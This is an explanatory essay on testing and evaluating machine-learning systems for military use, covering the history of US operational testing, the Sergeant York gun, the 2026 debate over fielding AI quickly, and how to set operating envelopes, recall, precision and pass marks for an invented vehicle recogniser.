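# Testing Military AI Before Fielding and Finding Where It Fails

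## What test and evaluation is, and what machine learning changes

Test and evaluation means measuring what a military system does and judging whether that is good enough for forces to rely on it. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence, and most of its vocabulary comes from testing aircraft, weapons and sensors. Testers use the same vocabulary for AI-enabled systems, in which at least one function depends on AI, but some of it fits them poorly. The AI in these systems is nearly always machine learning, which is software that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Most of the public guidance on testing such systems comes from the US Department of Defense.

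### The basic terms

Suppose a recogniser searches drone images and flags military vehicles for an analyst. To test it, a crew flies the drone over forty parked trucks and counts how many the recogniser flags. It flags thirty-four. Evaluation means judging whether that result is good enough. This requires knowing, besides the count, how much a missed truck would harm the unit, how many false alarms an analyst will tolerate, and whether trucks parked in the open look anything like the trucks the unit will be hunting.

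Verification checks a thing against its specification, and validation checks it against its intended use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, applies both terms to machine learning. Verifying a model (the trained software itself) means showing that it does its task reasonably well on data its developers kept out of training. Validating it means showing that this performance is adequate in the intended environment, for the way forces plan to use it. A hypothetical image recogniser could meet its specification by flagging 95 per cent of the trucks in a held-out set of images, and still fail validation because all the images were taken at midday in clear weather. The same two checks apply to the data. Verification checks that the labels are right, and validation checks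 that the images cover the mission. Accreditation, a term usually used alongside these two, is official approval for a stated use.

Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check technical performance. In operational testing, typical users operate the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to find out whether those users can do their mission with it. The Air Force traditionally tested aircraft in these two phases, with no overlap, according to *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to the designers. One that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed was cleared for fielding, which means release to forces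 for real use.

The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970) complained that the Pentagon was increasingly substituting good technical results for operational tests. It objected that a specification is a guess, made years earlier, about what combat will require. Equipment can meet every requirement in its contract and still face a threat that has changed since the specification was written. The report called such equipment "worse than useless".

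The test and evaluation master plan sets out the minimum and desired levels for each measured quantity, the criteria for judging the results, and the decision points, or milestones, that the results must inform. The programme office, which manages the purchase, writes the plan, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) specifies how to incorporate operational testing. The link to milestones matters because a test report that arrives after the production contract can influence very little.

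### How independent operational testing arose

The American system took shape after a run of troubled weapons programmes in the 1960s. In July 1970, President Nixon's Blue Ribbon Defense Panel reported that developmental testing, which it called "functional" testing, was basically sound, but that operational testing was "too infrequent, poorly designed and executed, and generally inadequate". According to *The Original Director for Test and Evaluation* (Hutchison, 2014), David Packard, then deputy secretary of defense, signed three memoranda in the first eight months of 1971. He gave the services about four months to separate their operational testers from the commands that developed equipment and to have the testers report straight to the service chief. He also created a deputy director for test and evaluation, who brought an independent recommendation to the meeting that decided on production.

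Packard's slogan was "fly before you buy". In testimony from March 1971, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Packard’s fly-before-you-buy principle* (2020), he conceded that building two rival bombers to compare was too expensive. Instead, the contractor would build three prototypes of the B-1, and the Air Force would test them thoroughly before any production decision. The Air Force did fly two competing designs for a cheaper ground-attack aircraft, and the winner became the A-10. In September 1971, in testimony excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *David Packard pitches prototyping* (2018), he blamed bad results on relying too heavily on paper studies and starting production before development was far enough along. Prototypes also partly addressed a doubt among the panel's own staff, who had thought operational testing was unlikely to finish in time for a yes or no on production unless the Pentagon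 radically changed how it bought things.

Packard's deputy director worked under the Pentagon's chief acquisition official, so the evaluator answered to the person responsible for development. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) explains why this is a problem even when everyone is honest. Programme managers win promotion by getting their programme to the next milestone. They tend to regard a deficiency as something they will fix later, and they have reason not to pass on bad results that could delay or end the programme. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (July 1983), Asman was still complaining that the Pentagon rushed weapons into production without thorough tests in realistic combat conditions.

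Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that September. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and the director reports directly to the secretary of defense. By law, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until initial operational testing is complete. The law also requires the director to state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat.

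Although the new office was legally independent, Congress's auditors found in 1987 that many of its reports repeated the services' own documents word for word. The office blamed a shortage of staff and, by the National Research Council's account, later relied less on those documents. Hutchison thinks that decades of attention to operational testing led the Pentagon to neglect developmental testing. The secretary of defense abolished the central office for developmental testing in 1999, and Congress restored it ten years later. Hutchison worked in that office and admits he is biased. Still, his argument that a programme should get development right, rather than treat the final test as the target, applies with some force to machine learning, where many faults come from data that developers gathered long before any soldier used the system.

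### Five difficulties with machine learning

Some AI poses no new testing problems. The Department of Defense considers expert systems, route planners that follow written rules and conventional grammar checkers "just software". For example, a programmer might write a vehicle finder that flags any hot object longer than five metres. It may be a poor finder, but a tester can read the rule, work out the correct output for any object, and try objects of 4.9 and 5.1 metres. The output changes abruptly at five metres, and the tester knows why. Large rule-based programs are also hard to test, but testers can trace a failure to a line of code that somebody wrote.

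In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from examples instead of a person writing it. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the algorithm adjusts them until the function's outputs fit the examples well. The guidebook lists five difficulties that result. The illustrations below all use the invented recogniser.

The first item on the list is unpredictable outputs. Suppose the hypothetical recogniser finds nine trucks in ten from a height of 300 metres, and nine in ten from 500. A tester used to physical equipment would expect about nine in ten at 400 metres, but the recogniser might find only six. Physical systems also change suddenly, but engineers usually know where to expect it. For example, they can predict from physics that an aircraft's behaviour will alter sharply near the speed of sound. Most machine learning has no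 theory that predicts where such changes will occur, so the conditions in which a system fails can be scattered among those in which it works. An average score is then a poor guide to worst-case performance, and the department advises testers to characterise the two separately.

Brittleness, a narrower problem, is sensitivity to small changes in input. Two frames of video, taken a fraction of a second apart, show the same truck with slightly different glare on the windscreen. The invented recogniser flags the truck in one frame and misses it in the other. This sensitivity undermines testers' long-standing practice of repeating a failed trial under the same conditions, because no crew can fly the same path twice and record the same pixels.

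Learned models are also opaque. If the invented recogniser flags a school bus as a military truck, its developers can inspect every number in the model without finding anything about buses. Techniques for explaining a model's outputs only sometimes give insight into such an error. Learned models are also harder to fix. A programmer can correct one faulty rule and leave the rest alone, but developers of a learned model often retrain it, which may introduce errors in cases it used to get right. Testers therefore need regression tests, which repeat earlier trials after a change to see whether anything has broken.

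The number of parameters also makes inspection hopeless. Models that process images may have hundreds of millions, and language models billions. If the invented recogniser had only 100 million, a tester who checked one every second, day and night, would need more than three years. The tester would also learn almost nothing, because a single parameter seldom means anything by itself. By contrast, a traditional statistical model of how far a shell flies might have five or six coefficients, one of which would represent the effect of air density.

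Finally, machine learning systems depend on their training data. If the developers of the invented recogniser collected all their pictures in summer, it may do badly over snow, and its summer scores will not show this. The National Academies study treats it as certain that models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the guidebook, point out that this dependence also makes the effect of corrupted data hard to detect. The same training inputs can also produce different models on different training runs, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, tells testers to allow for this.

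The five problems overlap considerably. A hundred million parameters would not be a concern if each had a plain meaning, so opacity and size are close to being one problem, and brittleness is part of why outputs are hard to predict. All five make it harder to infer from tested cases how a system will behave in untested ones. The Department of Defense puts this strongly, concluding that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Comprehensive testing has always meant describing the range of conditions, sampling it, and filling the gaps by reasoning from neighbouring points, since no air force can fly an aircraft at every combination of speed, height and weather. With machine learning, testers can't trust that reasoning. Retraining adds a further gap, since the version in service next year may not be the one that anybody tested.

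### AI and autonomy

"AI" and "autonomy" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Autonomy means that somebody has delegated a task to a machine, which then carries it out without outside control. AI is one way to build such a machine. A drone that loses its radio link and flies home along stored waypoints is autonomous in that task and needs no machine learning. The invented recogniser, by contrast, depends on machine learning but only flags vehicles, and an analyst decides what to do about them.

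The distinction between autonomy and AI matters to testers because autonomy may be a requirement ("the vehicle must park itself"), while using AI is normally a design choice. Designers may change that choice halfway through development, and the tests then have to change too. The stakes are higher for weapons. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A separate directive requires extra reviews of such weapons, including reviews of their testing.

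### The Air Force in 2023, and the guidance since

The Air Force's leaders asked the National Academies to examine how well their department could test AI. The committee found that the department tested AI through ad hoc processes. It had no service-wide body of AI experts and no general policy or infrastructure for testing autonomous systems that used AI. "We are not classically trained to do this," one speaker told the committee. The committee concluded that the department could not, at the time, successfully bring AI into its systems. The few AI capabilities in major programmes, such as those from the Pentagon's Project Maven, had arrived after fielding and outside the normal purchasing process.

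The committee thought the Air Force could build on existing methods, because the projects it reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practice and the systems engineering behind earlier aircraft and weapons still applied. But the committee saw no clear division between developmental and operational testing for software that developers keep retraining after it enters service. Its main remedy was a senior official, either a general or a civilian equivalent, with authority over AI testing across the whole department. A chief of AI test had been in office since 2022 but lacked the power to make changes on that scale.

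Those findings describe 2023, before most of the current guidance existed. In December 2024 the operational test office issued the manual on AI together with the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational testing generally. The developmental guidebook followed in February 2025, and the department's companion guidebook on autonomy, *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), came out that September. Instructions and manuals set requirements for programmes, while guidebooks describe how to meet them.

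The AI manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, as the invented recogniser would. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Jordan and Sparrow said in June 2025 that a second edition of the guidebook would cover both. Documents also address only part of the committee's criticism. Publishing a manual does not show that a service has trained testers, data and test ranges, which cost money and take years to build.

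Testing follows a rough order. A test team first settles why it is testing before full deployment and which decision the results must inform. It then sets the operating envelope (the stated range of conditions and tasks for the system), the pass marks and the test data. Next it works out how many trials it needs, searches for conditions in which the system fails, and looks for the point where more testing adds little information or more stress sharply reduces performance. Then it decides when to stop, moves from simulation to field trials with operators, and gives its evidence to the official who decides on fielding. The steps overlap in practice, and retraining the model can mean repeating several of them.

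## Why test before full deployment, and the case for fielding sooner

The usual argument for testing a military system before forces depend on it has four premises. Faults cost more to fix the later they are found. Some of the harm a faulty system does is permanent. Operators stop using a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Commanders cannot plan around a system unless they know where it stops working. If all four are true, it makes sense to learn as much as possible about a system before buying it in quantity. The first premise has the weakest evidence, although it looks the most quantitative.

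### Whether late fixes cost more

Software engineers have long said that a mistake in the requirements takes one unit of effort to fix immediately, five during design, ten during coding and fifty in testing. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the origin of such figures and found that almost every citation led back to one book, Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), whose data came from large systems of the 1970s. One table listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

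The researchers then checked the claim against 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their working time to the minute and recorded the phases in which each fault arose and was removed. Faults in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix when reviewers caught them at once and 24 minutes in system testing, but individual times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The only comparison that passed the statistical tests was for mistakes from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 minutes in unit testing, a threefold rise rather than a fiftyfold one.

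This does not disprove the premise for weapons. The typical project had six people and lasted two months, and all 171 used a disciplined method developed by the employer of two of the researchers. More importantly, the records stop before delivery, so they don't cover faults found in service. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about defence, and they think the old rule may still hold for decisions that are too expensive to reverse, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier. They also cite an intermediate case from defence, a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes took about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing.

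The premise holds for hardware for a physical reason. Once a factory has built a hundred guns with the wrong barrel, somebody has to rework or scrap them all. A learned model is different, since copying it takes almost no work. Suppose the invented recogniser was trained without any images of snow. Its developers need three weeks to collect and label winter images and two days to retrain, whether they discover the gap before or after fielding. After fielding, though, they must also load the new version at every unit and warn analysts that the recogniser now behaves differently. That might take a week with four trial units but months with two hundred, and analysts would go on missing trucks in the snow the whole time. A late fix to a learned model therefore takes longer mainly because more units rely on the model, and much less because the fault is older.

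Testing can also pay for itself without preventing fiftyfold costs. *How much testing is enough?* (Mortlock, 2018) reports Army estimates that put testing at $293 million for a missile, or 4 per cent of its lifetime cost, and $417 million for a combat vehicle, or 0.5 per cent. Mortlock, a former manager of Army programmes, warns against reading much into the percentages, because missile tests destroy the missile and a vehicle costs far more to run. Whether another test is worth its price depends on whether the result could change a decision. Still, these sums are small compared with the cost of a production run that has to be scrapped.

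### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army had such a production run with the Sergeant York, a radar-directed pair of 40-millimetre guns meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion. It wanted them in six and a half years from the programme's start in 1977, while comparable Army systems averaged twelve. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the Army tried to save time by scheduling less testing before production than usual and by finishing development while the factory was already building guns. The contract offered three annual batches at fixed prices if the Army ordered each by a set date, but it did not require the gun to work by then. The Army ordered the first two batches, which totalled 146 guns.

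In September 1984, Connor (1984), an official from the same audit office, told a Senate committee about a durability test in which the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles. The testers ran short of time and fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. In its summary for Congress, the Army said only that the testers had conducted fewer events than planned. Connor also said the auditors had warned earlier that, under the rigid schedule, serious problems might surface too late to correct.

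Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, held back further production and ordered tests under battlefield conditions, which Time reported as costing $54 million. In the first half of 1985 the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, though Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. After the first test in a realistic battlefield setting, the new Director of Operational Test and Evaluation concluded that the gun was ineffective at air defence and out of action too much of the time to be suitable for combat. Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Army had received 64 guns (newspapers counted 65) and the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), the maker, Ford Aerospace, replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual requirements. It had met most of the specifications, but this did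 not help troops under attack from helicopters.

The case against the gun was less clear-cut than its cancellation suggests. The Army judged that the gun had done significantly better than the weapon it would replace. In the final test, pilots playing the Russians could hover up to six kilometres from their targets, beyond the gun's effective reach. The Army objected that real Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance over Europe's hilly and often overcast terrain, but Pentagon officials overruled it, according to Stars and Stripes (1985). GAO could not separate the problems caused by the hurried schedule from the gun's inherent technical difficulties.

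With an earlier test, decision-makers would have learned about the cannon's short range before they ordered 146 guns, instead of in the fourth year of production. By then, even cancelling the programme was expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) described scrap heaps of parts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Weinberger still expected the cancellation to save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The Army did not get the speed it wanted, either. When the programme ended, the Army expected the first unit to be ready in March 1987 at the earliest, ten years after the start.

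### Permanent harm, trust and planning

The other three premises do not depend on how the cost of repair rises. The second is almost self-evident where a system can kill. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries were running largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust whatever the system displayed. A Pentagon advisory task force later found that the crews had no way to question the system when its assumptions stopped holding.

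Patriot had decades of testing behind it, though, which makes it an awkward example of how more testing would prevent such deaths. It supports the narrower claim that testers need to put the crew and the machine together in conditions where the assumptions built into the machine fail. The premise is also much weaker for systems that can do little harm. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worries that the Pentagon will slow itself down by testing every system the same way. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he argues that it should hold a personnel-administration system to quite different criteria from a weapon.

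Wallin also gives an example about trust, involving software that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to fly a fighter in a dogfight. In simulation, the software easily beat a human pilot. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot aboard, who could switch it off. When test pilots took back control, it was often because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the engineers in simulation. Wallin concludes that operators should take part from early development. One anecdote about test pilots, whose job is to be cautious, can't establish how ordinary crews would react, but it does point to a real risk that pilots will switch off software that performed well in simulation.

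Operators can also trust a system too much. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target recogniser that was right about 25 per cent of the time while it reported about 90 per cent confidence. These rough figures come from spoken remarks, not a published test. An analyst who trusted that confidence would expect about nine in ten answers to be right, when only about one in four would be. Users can learn to work with an unreliable system if its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, but if it is equally confident in every answer, they cannot tell which ones to doubt and may not discover an error until they have acted on it. A tester with labelled images can find the mismatch before the system is fielded by comparing its stated confidence with the share of correct answers.

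Knowing a system's limits is most directly useful in planning. Imagine that the invented recogniser finds nine trucks in ten in the open and five in ten under trees, but a commander knows only the average, seven in ten. Three trucks are hidden in a wood, and the recogniser flags nothing. If each miss is independent, the commander will put the chance of missing all three at 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 in 37. Using the figure for trees, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 8. The real chance is probably higher, because whatever hides one truck tends to hide its neighbours. A commander with separate figures for open ground and woodland would know to send a patrol.

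### The case for fielding sooner

People who want to field sooner argue that forces are already fighting, or may soon be, with whatever they have now, so a flawed system should be compared with the present way of doing the job, which also has flaws. Suppose that analysts working alone find six vehicles in ten, and that with the invented recogniser they would find eight. Six more months of testing and retraining would raise this to eight and a half. If 100 enemy vehicles pass in front of the drones each month, the delay means 120 fewer detections out of 600 vehicles. The improved recogniser would then find only five more vehicles a month than the earlier version, so it would take two years to make up the loss. Fielding now is the cautious choice if the undetected vehicles are killing people.

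The enemy also changes during a long test programme. The Blue Ribbon panel's staff made this complaint in 1970. The Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, points out in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) that years can still pass between setting a programme's requirements and its final operational assessment. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, said at the event where Wallin spoke that AI becomes outdated without regular updates, especially in a war, and may end up worse than no AI. He expected updates within hours or days. He doubted that each one could go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war", and wondered whether units should have their own qualified AI testers.

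Some things about a system can also be learned only by using it in the field. The Defense Science Board observed that much of what people learn about a system's performance comes after formal testing has finished. It wanted testing to begin before a programme formally starts and to continue after the system is fully operational. It cited commercial firms, which test products early, accept some failures and revise the design. Their phones and cars then report faults automatically while customers use them. Both sides of this dispute can cite the board, because it wanted both earlier testing and more learning in service.

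Some delays also achieve very little. Mortlock ran the Army's search for a new camouflage pattern, which spent $10 million on testing over six years. He thought carefully controlled trials, in which soldiers looked for uniforms in photographs on a screen, had answered the main question. Senior leaders trusted field trials more and asked for another round each time the decision came up. As the project manager, he was hardly neutral, but his account is plausible because an official is seldom blamed for the delay when asking for another test but may well be blamed for approving a bad system.

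Ukraine has taken learning from use much further by testing at the front. Manufacturers send drones and software to fighting units, operators try them against Russian forces, and engineers use the operators' complaints to improve the next version. This exposes the systems to current Russian jamming, which no test range can reproduce exactly. But performance is hard to measure at the front. A crew that loses a drone behind enemy lines often cannot tell whether jamming, gunfire or a software fault brought it down. Nor can anyone count the vehicles a recogniser missed in enemy territory, because the total is unknown, as it would not be in a test with forty parked trucks. Ukraine is also under attack and has fewer alternatives than a peacetime force, so the balance of risks that justifies its practice does not automatically apply to other forces.

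### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The United States adopted the case for speed as policy on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon. (The Department of Defense had begun calling itself the Department of War a few months earlier.) The Department of War (2026) argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and so "speed wins". Hegseth wrote, without estimating either risk, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

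Two of Hegseth's orders directly affect testing. He told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get their latest models to forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. This order concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems that AI companies sell, so a specialised image recogniser would not be covered. He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be eliminated, alongside contracting and hiring rules, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

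The board cannot waive the law that requires operational testing before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production. But most of the instructions for AI testers in the Pentagon's manuals and guidebooks are departmental policy, and the board could presumably waive many of them. A commercial model that the department pays to use may never become a major programme with a production line, in which case the law would not apply to it.

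Hegseth asked for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get AI tools quickly and send back feedback within days. He still ordered measures of usage and of effect on the mission. Usage is easy to count but is a poor measure of accuracy. If the invented recogniser flagged twice as many school buses, analysts might well spend more time using it. A measure of mission effect would be much more useful, but it requires a comparison with how the mission would have gone without the tool. The memorandum leaves that problem to the AI office.

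Apart from testing, the 30-day deadline is hard to meet because officials must authorise software as secure before it can run on a military network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services it examined. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, notes that the Barrier Removal Board deals with such delays case by case, after they arise. He would prefer a standing route for one service to accept a model that another has already certified. Without such a route, the department would need a fresh exception for nearly every new model.

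### Kane and Chaudhry's reply

In a reply published in August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They want security authorisation to go faster, with provisional approval and continuous monitoring as the default for models that change every few months. But they object that the Pentagon is treating two different checks as one. Security authorisation establishes whether a program endangers the network that hosts it, while capability evaluation, which they refuse to relax, establishes whether the program does what the seller claims, in what conditions, and how it goes wrong.

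They support this with figures from Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. No results have been published in the two years since, so nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed. Maven may still be useful, since a faster but less accurate system can help if people check its output. But checking takes time, and officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which would leave little time for each even with many analysts working in parallel.

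Kane and Chaudhry also claim that rushing is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. This is plausible, but they give no example of a unit abandoning a model for that reason, and in their Patriot example the crews trusted the system too much. Both errors are possible, because without a record of where a system fails, operators have no good basis for deciding how much to trust it. Kane and Chaudhry also note that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. This suggests that waiving rules is not enough to produce working systems, though a project can miss a deadline for many reasons.

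As a remedy, they propose that universities and federally funded research centres test each new model version against human analysts on classified data, partly because the Pentagon now relies on sellers' own test results and has cut its test staff. They do not estimate how long such an evaluation would take, which supporters of the 30-day rule would want to know because the rule could accommodate two weeks of testing but not six months.

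### Limited trials and full deployment

Much of this dispute arises because "fielding" can mean either a limited trial or full deployment. In a limited trial, a few units use the system for a fixed time and someone records the results, while the old way of working continues. In full deployment, forces have the system at the planned scale, train on it, and give up the old way. Nearly every argument for speed is for early contact with real users and enemies, which a trial can provide. The arguments for caution are mostly about depending on the system and using it at scale.

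For the invented recogniser, a trial might involve four teams of analysts, each receiving 125 images a day. A second analyst checks every image without seeing the recogniser's flags. If a hidden fault causes a miss in one image in 500, there will be about one miss a day across the four teams, and the second analyst has a fair chance of catching it. At full scale, with 200 teams, the same fault would cause fifty misses a day. These would be much harder to notice because the second analysts would have gone back to other work, since saving their time was the reason for buying the recogniser.

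The trial would also measure how many vehicles analysts find with the recogniser, a figure that supporters of early fielding have to assume. In the earlier example, fielding at once was the better choice because analysts found eight vehicles in ten with the recogniser and six in ten without it. Somebody has to measure both figures. If analysts with the recogniser actually found five in ten, because they had stopped looking closely at images without flags, early fielding would make detection worse from the first day.

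Hegseth's strategy does not separate trials from full deployment. The field experimentation he calls for is close to a series of trials, and few of his critics would object to that. But the 30-day rule applies to deployment, and he wants rapid model updates "across all echelons", which means at every level of command. That is harder to defend for a model that helps choose targets than for one that drafts routine correspondence. Kane and Chaudhry would keep any model out of a targeting cell until it has proved accurate in comparison with human analysts.

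Trials have limits. Units that volunteer are often keener and more skilled than average, so their results may make the system look better than it is. An enemy who sees a new system in use can start working on a counter to it. An automatic weapon may do irreversible harm on the first day of a trial, even if few units have it, so it needs much more testing before any unit receives it. Trials also tend to become permanent without anybody deciding that they should. A unit gets used to the recogniser, a busy commander reassigns the second analyst, and the system is then in full use. Similarly, GAO found that the Army's fixed-price options for the Sergeant York put pressure on officials to keep ordering on schedule despite the known risks. To guard against a trial becoming permanent by default, a test team has to write down before it starts which conditions it covers, what result would be good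 enough, and when it ends.

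## Setting the operating envelope, the pass marks and the test data

A programme usually begins with an aim such as "help analysts find enemy vehicles". A test team can't pass or fail a system on that aim, because it leaves open which vehicles count, from what height, in what weather, and how many the system may miss. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable among the difficulties testers face. To make the aim testable, the team has to state the conditions of use, set a pass mark, and find images to test the system on.

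### The invented recogniser and its envelope

Suppose a small drone photographs a district every morning. The invented recogniser labels each still image "target" or "no target". An analyst opens only the images labelled "target" and decides which locations to report. The recogniser's requirement is to flag at least 85 per cent of the images that show a military vehicle, anywhere within this operating envelope:

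| Factor | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 200 to 600 metres | Lower or higher |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow (daylight only) | Fog, darkness |
| Terrain | Open ground, woodland, town | Coast, high mountains |
| Image blur | A smear of up to 6 pixels | A longer smear |
| Vehicle types | Military trucks, tanks, armoured personnel carriers | Motorcycles, towed guns |
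| Decoys | Inflatable and plywood copies, which count as "no target" | Real vehicles left as bait |

Some of these entries settle arguments that would otherwise start after the test. The table counts a flagged inflatable tank as a false alarm, because the analyst loses a minute and may send a patrol to investigate a decoy. Without that entry, the vendor would want to count it as a success, since the decoy looks exactly like a tank. The table also limits smear in pixels, which anyone can measure, because a standard such as "reasonably sharp images" would let either side throw out inconvenient pictures.

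An envelope can be too narrow because the vendor drew it around the images it already had. The recogniser then passes its tests over open ground in clear weather, but the unit that receives it operates in a forest in November. An envelope can also be too broad. No test team can collect enough images to cover "all weather, all terrain", so the team tests whatever conditions are easy to reach, and the report still includes the broad claim. Often the easiest way to find either mistake is to ask the operators how they fly. For example, if ground fire keeps their drones above 700 metres, the envelope in the table is useless to them.

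Testers also need some images from outside the envelope, because units will stray beyond it. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to find out whether users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its envelope. For the recogniser, this might mean testing a few hundred images from 700 metres, with no pass mark. The analyst needs to know whether the recogniser gradually flags less at that height or starts flagging barns by mistake. This work is fairly easy for a system that does one thing to one kind of input, but much harder for a language model that accepts any request a user can type.

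### Accuracy, precision and recall

When an image contains a target, a recogniser can flag it (a hit) or miss it. When there is no target, it can leave the image unflagged or raise a false alarm. Accuracy is the share of all images it labels correctly, recall is the share of target images it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

These numbers can differ greatly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a target, and the recogniser has a recall of 0.95 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the images without a target.

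| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No target | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

It labels 95 + 9,702 = 9,797 images correctly, so its accuracy is about 98 per cent. But only 95 of its 293 flags are right, so its precision is about 32 per cent, and about two in three flagged images contain no target. Accuracy is misleadingly high here because 99 per cent of the images are empty. A recogniser that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate, which is higher than this one. The Department of Defense makes the same point with a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack" and is 99.99999 per cent accurate.

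The share of images that show a target is the base rate, here one in a hundred. Precision depends heavily on it. Suppose a vendor tests the same software on 5,000 images with targets and 5,000 without, and gets 4,750 hits and 100 false alarms. Precision is 98 per cent, which is accurate for that test, but the unit will still get 32 per cent. If targets are rarer than expected, at one image in a thousand, precision falls to under 5 per cent. Testers can avoid this error by measuring recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculating precision for the base rate they expect in the field. This works only if the empty images in the test resemble those in the field, because farmland full of tractors will produce more false alarms than bare sand.

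Raising recall usually raises the false-alarm rate too. Most recognisers give each image a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which an image counts as a target. Lowering the threshold detects more military vehicles but also causes more false alarms, such as tractors. Testers can plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, on a graph called an ROC curve, and then choose a point on it with the users.

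Developers often prefer a single score that combines precision and recall. The usual one is F1, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A model with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with those values swapped. A commander looking for rocket launchers would strongly prefer one model to the other. The Department of Defense thinks decision-makers in most real missions would too, and it wants testers to check which measure the developers optimised during training. If the developers tuned the recogniser for accuracy when the unit needed recall, they will have produced a model that rarely flags anything, and more training of the same kind will not fix it.

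### Choosing the pass marks

The team derives the 0.85 in the requirement from the share of vehicles the commander wants found. In the earlier example, analysts working alone found six vehicles in ten, and with the recogniser they would find eight. Suppose the commander adopts eight in ten as the goal and analysts wrongly dismiss one correct flag in twenty. The recogniser must then have a recall of at least 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, which the team rounds up to 0.85.

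This calculation assumes that analysts will rarely dismiss a correct flag, which the team should test. Analysts who see two false alarms for every real target may become careless and dismiss one correct flag in five. The recogniser and analysts together would then find only 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent, of the vehicles, even though the recogniser had met its pass mark exactly. The goal of finding eight in ten should also depend on the consequences of a miss. It may be fine if a missed truck means a gap on a map, but far too low if the missed vehicle could be a rocket launcher within range of a base.

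False alarms need a limit of their own, since a recogniser that flags every image has perfect recall. If an analyst spends 30 seconds on each flag, 293 flags take about two and a half hours, while looking at all 10,000 images at the same pace would take 83 hours. A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent is therefore good enough for this job, despite the low precision. If the same software were choosing targets for a weapon that fired at every flag, 198 of its 293 shots would be at the wrong thing, and no level of recall would make that acceptable. A unit that finds a new use for the recogniser therefore needs to set a new pass mark for that use.

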